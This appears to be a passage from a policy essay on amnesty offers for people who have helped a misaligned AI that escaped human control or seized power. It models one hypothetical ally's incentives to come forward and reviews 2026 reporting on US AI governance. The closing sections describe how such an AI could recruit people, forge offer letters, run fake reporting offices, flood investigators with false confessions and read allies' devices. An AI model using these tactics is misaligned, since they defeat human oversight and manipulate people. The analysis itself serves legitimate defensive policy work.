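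If the AI has won, *p* is one and there is no prosecutor left to bargain with. Leaving then benefits Dana herself only if V is below −D, which with these figures means that the AI treats its loyal allies even worse than its traitors. A convinced ally may still repudiate the AI once she sees how it uses its power. This could matter if the AI depended on people to run power stations or repair machines, because enough refusals might weaken its hold. If it no longer needed anyone, she could perhaps warn a family or hide a fugitive, but she could not undo its victory.

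### Whether any government has offered terms

A brief search of news and official pages up to mid-November 2026 found no government that had offered terms to people who had helped an AI. US policy has focused on developers. Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump set up on 4 October, said of companies whose AI hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) also reports that the force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president.

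Proposed federal laws have the same focus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft bill Anthropic is lobbying for that would let a judge halt the release of a dangerous model. It also describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence.

American officials seem to have accepted that fear of punishment keeps people silent. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic reported this itself, and Trump's AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the task force met on 12 November and discussed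 how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them.

The reasoning applies equally to Dana, but the proposed relief would protect organisations, not her. If her employer could report safely, it would have more reason to report her. The Manhattan programme has the same drawback. Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Announces Revised Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Program for Financial Crimes* says that the programme's promise not to prosecute a company does not extend to its employees.

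Some writers have proposed offering terms to the AI itself. *Model Amnesty Project*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI which has escaped human control should receive amnesty if it agrees to obey the law and cooperate. In a summary published by the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and bring basic lawsuits, hoping that an AI with something to lose would avoid conflict.

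Neither plan is meant for people like Dana, but an amnesty for the AI could suddenly expose her to prosecution. An AI that agreed to cooperate would presumably have to hand over its records, including every message she sent, and it would go free while she faced trial. If she thought it might accept such a deal, she would have a reason to confess first, as a member of a cartel does, even though she has never met another ally.

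### What a standing offer would have to specify

Dana has to know which acts an offer covers before she gives her name. It should cover what she did up to the day she first makes contact and treat any later crime separately, so that she still has a reason to refuse the next request. People who organised other allies, or who meant to kill, would get less or nothing.

Deaths that nobody intended are harder to deal with. If the offer excluded everyone who had contributed to a death, Dana's L would stay at 17 and, with T at 3, she would never leave. Suppose it promised instead to halve her prison term. Prison accounts for 12 of the 17, so L would fall to 11 and she would leave when *p* was below about 0.15. That threshold is low, but the offer would give her some reason to come forward, and the technician's family would still see her punished. The offer should also promise the family compensation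 and an account of how he died, because people will not tolerate it for long if victims get nothing.

An offer to the AI's allies should set separate rewards for stopping and for giving evidence. An ally who still believes in the AI might accept the smaller reward for stopping, then return later to give evidence for the larger one. Nobody should have to renounce the AI to qualify, because investigators cannot check whether a person means it, and frightened people would say the same words as sincere ones.

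The promise must also bind everyone who could prosecute her. In the United States this would take an agreement between federal and state prosecutors, and treaties would also be useful if the AI had helpers in several countries. A law would be safer than a department's policy, because a new administration can drop a policy while an ally is still deciding whether to trust it.

Dana also has to know that the offer is real. SDNY published its eligibility criteria and a model letter with its programme (US Department of Justice, *SDNY Announces Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure and Cooperation*, 2026), so a lawyer can compare any letter with the official version. But an AI could copy the model letter too, so the final promise should come from a person, in an office that Dana can find for herself, with her own lawyer present. She should be able to ask for it without using her phone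 or work computer, because the AI may be reading both.

Her lawyer should be able to describe the case without naming her and get a provisional answer within days. If companies can get one in two to three weeks, a person in danger should not have to wait longer. Once she accepts a deal, she will need protection, perhaps a new home, and someone to handle whatever the AI publishes about her. She should lose the deal if she lies about anything important.

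### The case against announcing it in advance

The AI can also read the offer and work to undermine it. If the terms exclude anyone who has caused a death, it can arrange for each recruit to cause one early. If only the first ally to come forward gets immunity, it can tell the rest that someone else already has it. It could forge offer letters, or set up a false office that reports anyone who confesses. It could also send the real office hundreds of invented confessions, until the staff could no longer pick out the true ones.

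A misaligned AI might even use an offer of amnesty to recruit people. A manager who hesitates to take a bribe may be less afraid if the AI tells her she can always claim immunity later. Any amnesty creates this moral hazard, and here the recruiter could explain the terms to each person in private. Publishing the offer might also lead people who had never considered helping such an AI to see doing so as a forgivable mistake.

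A secret offer would avoid most of these problems, and it could work for allies the police have already identified. It could not reach Dana, because nobody knows she exists. A government that waited for a crisis to announce an offer would also have to draft the terms, persuade other prosecutors and win the public's trust in the same few weeks. That would come close to making the fourth premise true.

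The government can safely publicize some parts of an offer but would do better to keep others back. It could announce the office, the right to an anonymous answer and the protection from retaliation. It could also promise immunity for minor acts that people report before anyone gets hurt, since an AI gains little from knowing that a woman who passed on a staff rota can go to the police. For deaths, it could publish only a maximum sentence and let the office decide the actual sentence case by case. Dana would then know the longest sentence she could get if she came forward, but not the exact one, and the AI would have no clear cutoff for leniency to push her past.
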